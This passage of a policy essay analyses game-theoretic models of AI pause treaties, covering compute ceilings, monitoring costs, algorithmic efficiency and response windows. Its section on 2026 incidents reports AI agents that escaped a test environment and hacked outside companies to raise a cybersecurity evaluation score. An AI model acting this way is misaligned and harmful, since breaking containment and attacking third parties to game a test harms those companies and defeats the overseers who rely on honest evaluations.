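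*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines parts of both views. In its model, a joint pause makes both countries better off, but each would gain from a secret advance unless monitoring deterred it. The agreement is possible only if enough monitoring to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from the pause. It also depends on the response window, the time left to answer a breach.

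### Companies and states

Competing companies have less reason than states to restrain themselves. A company can lose no more than everything it has in a disaster, while most of the harm falls on other people. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms cared about the wider losses. In RAND's terms, c is smaller for a company than for a government responsible for a whole population.

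But companies are subject to a government that can change their payoffs. With A, B and x as before and c = 10, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if the expected penalty for racing is more than 6. If it is more than 16, restraint is a company's best choice even when its rival races, so the companies no longer need to trust each other. If the government catches half of all breaches, the fine must exceed 12 to achieve the first result and 32 to achieve the second. A company that expected to bear only 2 of the shared cost would need an expected penalty of more than 14 to restrain itself, even if its rival did so.

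Fines deter less when the prize is very large, because a company can't pay more than it is worth and a winner might gain enough to cover any fine. Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power also applies here, since a company that controlled superintelligence might be able to defy the government. Licences and inspections that stop a forbidden run before it finishes would be safer than punishment afterwards. A government can also make companies disclose their internal models, which would shorten the hidden lead that Fudenberg and Koh worry about.

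No authority can impose such penalties on the United States or China. Each can threaten the other with sanctions, export controls or a renewed race, but carrying out these threats hurts both, as a price war hurts the members of a cartel. States can also refuse to join, whereas companies can escape a national law only by moving abroad. Heavier penalties would deter members from cheating but give a hesitant government more reason to stay out.

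Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, although each affects the other. Fear of a foreign rival weakens support for limits at home, and a national law cannot stop that rival from training larger models. A treaty would rely on each government to control its own companies. American sceptics of arms control expect courts to hold American companies to the treaty while China's government lets its developers break it. Inspectors would need to be able to check compliance inside both countries without relying on either government's word.

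## How sudden changes would affect a compute limit

A treaty on training compute would have to hold for years in a field that changes every few months. An accident might strengthen it by convincing rivals that racing is too dangerous, while a discovery that made racing more effective would weaken it. Better algorithms could undermine the limit even if nobody's intentions changed, because developers would need less compute to train an equally capable model.

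In the RAND model with A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 16 by racing alone. This exceeds the shared harm c, so both countries race. A shock can change any of these numbers, the chance p that a round passes without AGI, or the time a country needs to notice a breach and respond.

### Accidents, breakthroughs and forecasts

Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident, and both governments raise their estimate of the shared harm from 10 to 20. Mutual restraint then becomes an equilibrium. But if the governments are already racing, they will stop only if each is at least 80 percent confident that the other will stop too. If one government still puts the harm at 10, both will keep racing.

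A breakthrough can undo the effect of the accident. If automated research makes racing more effective, the restrained country's chance of being first might drop from 0.3 to 0.2. Racing while the other country holds back is then worth 0.3 × 80 = 24, which is more than the harm of 20.

The last column of the table shows when the threat of a permanent race can still sustain restraint, assuming racing brings in no extra revenue before AGI arrives. The condition is that c exceeds (1 − p) times the gain.

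| Shock | Gain from racing alone | Shared harm | Restraint possible in a single round? | Restraint possible with permanent punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | No | If p is above 0.38 |
| Accident raises c to 20 | 16 | 20 | Yes | At any p |
| Accident, then breakthrough cuts x to 0.2 | 24 | 20 | No | If p is above 0.17 |
| Breakthrough without an accident | 24 | 10 | No | If p is above 0.58 |
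| Accident, then A rises to 130 | 22 | 20 | No | If p is above 0.09 |

An accident could also help without changing anyone's view of the ultimate danger. Abraham and colleagues note that accidents might provoke a public backlash that slows whoever is racing. If the backlash raised x from 0.3 to 0.4, racing alone would bring a gain of only 8, less than the original harm of 10.

A safety advance can have the opposite effect. If a new technique cuts c from 20 to 14, racing becomes the better choice again, and each country gets 60 − 14 = 46 instead of the 60 it got under restraint. Both countries end up worse off because they now race, even though the technique makes racing less dangerous.

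News that AGI is close lowers p. If a rival needs six months to react to a breach, shortening the average wait for AGI from two years to six months cuts p from 0.78 to 0.37, which is slightly too low to sustain restraint at c = 10. With these numbers, the agreement breaks once the expected wait is about as short as the reaction time. At c = 20 and a gain of 16, the same news doesn't break the agreement, because a country would lose by racing alone even if AGI arrived in the next round.

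Abraham and colleagues keep p constant, but they acknowledge that accumulated research could make AGI more likely each round. Rivals might then foresee a date when restraint will fail. Since the race and its dangers would come anyway, neither would have much reason to hold back before that date, and at c = 10 both would start racing immediately.

### More efficient algorithms

As algorithms and training data improve, a fixed compute limit allows stronger models every year. Estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

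The study covered only pretraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes the later stages of training and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute where Scher and colleagues work, measures how quickly developers can match a capability that others have already reached. It found gains of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025 and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year. This catch-up rate is the most relevant one for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP because many existing models took more compute than that to train.

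The price of using AI has also fallen 13-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. But prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, so they are a poor guide to training efficiency.

The table shows how different rates would affect a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The last column is for 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, assuming they run at half speed.

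| Efficiency gain per year | Time until 10^24 FLOP achieves what 10^25 does today | Ceiling needed after three years to hold capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^23 | 6 months |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10^21 | 35 hours |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 1.3 × 10^20 | 4 hours |

These rates might not continue under a ceiling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If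 training runs stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop too. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger.

Better data might keep efficiency rising even if training runs stopped growing. Epoch AI thinks better data, including the use of strong models to train weaker ones, explains much of the recent progress. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the stronger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Scher and colleagues would leave existing models above the ceiling in use. Those models could be used to train new ones that stay below it, unless inspectors also checked the training data.

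Limits on research would be difficult to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations in two recent models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need bigger tests, which are easier to detect. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level.

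If efficiency improves steadily and everyone shares the new methods, the balance between rivals stays the same, but models that comply with the limit become more dangerous. A secret discovery by one member also changes the balance, as the breakthrough that lowered x did.

### New developers and new chips

If a newcomer races, members may lose their reason for restraint, because they may suffer the shared harm even if they comply. If an outsider will cause the harm anyway with probability y, the members' restraint reduces the expected harm by only (1 − y)c. When c = 20, that reduction is less than the gain of 16 once y exceeds 20 percent.

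Newcomers can catch up quickly. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh cites an Epoch AI estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He argues that data drives most progress and that rivals can extract it from a model's answers. Extracting data this way would help a newcomer catch up to a paused leader, but the newcomer would need to do more of its own research to move ahead.

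Newcomers would also need chips, and some could already have them. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a company, and it attributed 1.1 million of these to China. Koopmanschap and Barten say the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They think nobody can currently build a secret factory for advanced AI chips, though this could change if less advanced chips became sufficient for dangerous training.

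An interruption at the chipmaker TSMC would slow most developers at once, while a new chip factory outside the coalition would help outsiders catch up. Even without a shock, growth in the supply of chips can weaken a pause.

### Why time to respond runs out

Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop work on new capabilities but continue safety research. Initially, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly carried on, the follower would have less to copy as the gap closed, so it would need 12 months to catch up. The leader would have those 12 months to discover the breach and restart its programme.

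Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and sole control of advanced AI another 4, which the countries share equally if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. These assumptions give four payoffs:

- Both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- Advancing while the other pauses: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
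- Both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- Pausing while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing, so the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Compliance pays if the chance of being caught is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a continuing breach, and w the response window in months. The chance of discovery within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

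m ≥ 0.383/w.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation raises it by 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so each country will accept m only up to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.056, so the critical response window is 6.89 months.

The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, which leaves time to spare. But Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, whether or not the countries are using it to develop new capabilities. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and closes the same gap in less time.

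| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would rather race and get a payoff of 1.0. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would be possible only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the limit last until month 31.8, and doubling it would make the agreement impossible from the start.

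The agreement can also last longer if the follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research. Gan estimates that this reduces the risk under cooperation by about a third. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months, and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

Deterring a rational cheat requires much less monitoring than preventing a breach. With the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting this rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperation.

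Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, so no agreement could begin at the baseline monitoring cost. American companies may be at least this closely matched. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position on Epoch AI's capability index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and models typically held it for about seven weeks.

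The dates also depend on how fast compute grows. Gan assumes a fourfold increase each year. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to mid-2026, the peak speed of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold and their capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). If a breach becomes decisive after a year's worth of full-speed progress, Gan's formula for two equal rivals implies that cooperation can last until month 12.4 at fourfold growth, month 16.6 at 2.6-fold growth and month 11.5 at 4.6-fold growth. The faster rate may be more relevant if AI agents do much of the research. A treaty could also slow growth by giving companies less reason to buy chips.

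An accident has a less certain effect here than in RAND's model. If it raised the perceived risk of a two-sided race from 40 percent to more than 53 percent and changed nothing else, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breach. The threat to restart would no longer be credible, so monitoring would not deter cheating. But if the accident also raised the perceived risk from a single racer above 34 percent, cheating would be unattractive even without punishment. The model therefore suggests that an accident helps most if it convinces governments that even one racer is too dangerous.

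No evidence supports the values Gan assigns to survival and control, so the dates illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how long a treaty would last. The calculation treats each review separately and leaves out repeated renewals, which might make cooperation easier. It also leaves out false alarms, which might make cooperation harder. Both sides racing remains an equilibrium throughout. Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a paused leader, although in the model's simulation the leader can restart after the three-year pause and still reach the most advanced AI first.

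The assumed level of safety research may be optimistic too. At full speed, Gan's developers devote about 9 percent of their research compute to safety. Anthropic measured 6 percent in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported that Sam Altman, previously a leading advocate of faster development, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said that companies might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, and told reporters he had discussed the need with White House officials.

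The breach explains only part of the change in attitudes, because Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism almost seven weeks earlier, when it disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its code. In RAND's terms, such automation may raise c by making AI harder to control, but it may also lower x by making racing more effective. The same news can therefore make companies both more worried and more reluctant to slow down alone.

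The companies' conduct changed less than their statements. OpenAI's pauses were temporary, and a company has its own reasons to stop training while it repairs a security failure. Anthropic's unverified two-month postponement of its next flagship model is better evidence of restraint, since a leading model usually keeps its lead for less than two months. But a delay in pretraining may not delay the release by as much.

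Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining results barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2 and again with an unreleased model. Companies that expect their rivals to race would keep improving their models even if they sincerely wanted a common limit. So would companies that only wanted to appear responsible, because a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires little of them while no agreement exists.

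On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that they promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also report in *AISN #83* the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

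The clearest change was that outsiders could observe more. METR investigated the agents' behaviour in the July attack and separately assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. OpenAI published pretraining results that companies normally keep secret, which gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. These steps could make a future limit easier to monitor, though they did not limit anyone's training.

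### Adjustable ceilings and review dates

Scher and colleagues would let members change the ceiling after the treaty takes effect, with only a few governments needed to approve a change. A lower ceiling could offset gains in efficiency, but members would have to agree on how large those gains were. If they cut the ceiling threefold each year while efficiency improved tenfold, then after two years a compliant run could achieve what would originally have required about 11 times the compute allowed by the first ceiling.

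Lower ceilings are also harder to enforce, because a smaller hidden site is enough to exceed them. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones, so adjustments would work better if members located existing chips before the ceiling had to fall far.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants the industry to specify in advance what developers must achieve before they exceed a first limit, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. This could prevent a race when safety progress lowers c, because members would already have agreed on how to relax the limit. They would still have to judge whether a developer had met the conditions, and the developer closest to the limit would have the most to gain from a lenient judgment.

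Choosing the first limit is also hard. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki says that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at a given perplexity. An emergency rule could let members tighten the limit when a model showed unexpected abilities. An escape clause that let members exceed the limit would be riskier, because a country that trains a model above the limit keeps what it has learned, whereas an oil producer can offset extra output by producing less later.

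Review dates can help if they come soon enough. In Gan's example, a three-year pause is unsupportable from month 18.9 to month 31.8, after which too little of the pause remains for a secret programme to catch up. If the pause ended by about month 25.8, a follower that cheated after month 18.9 would not have time to overtake the leader before the scheduled restart. It could still narrow the gap, which Gan's payoffs do not account for. A fixed end date also gives both countries a reason to stockpile chips and prepare for the race that might follow.

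Renewing the pause would not restore the lost time, because the added chips would still exist. By month 24, a follower could catch up in 5.74 months, so a new pause would begin with less than the critical window unless monitoring had become cheaper or cooperation more valuable. A cap on chip production, which Scher and colleagues include in their proposal, addresses the cause more directly. If compute stopped growing, catch-up time in Gan's model would stop falling. New training methods could still shorten it, so members would have to limit research too, or keep getting better at detecting breaches.
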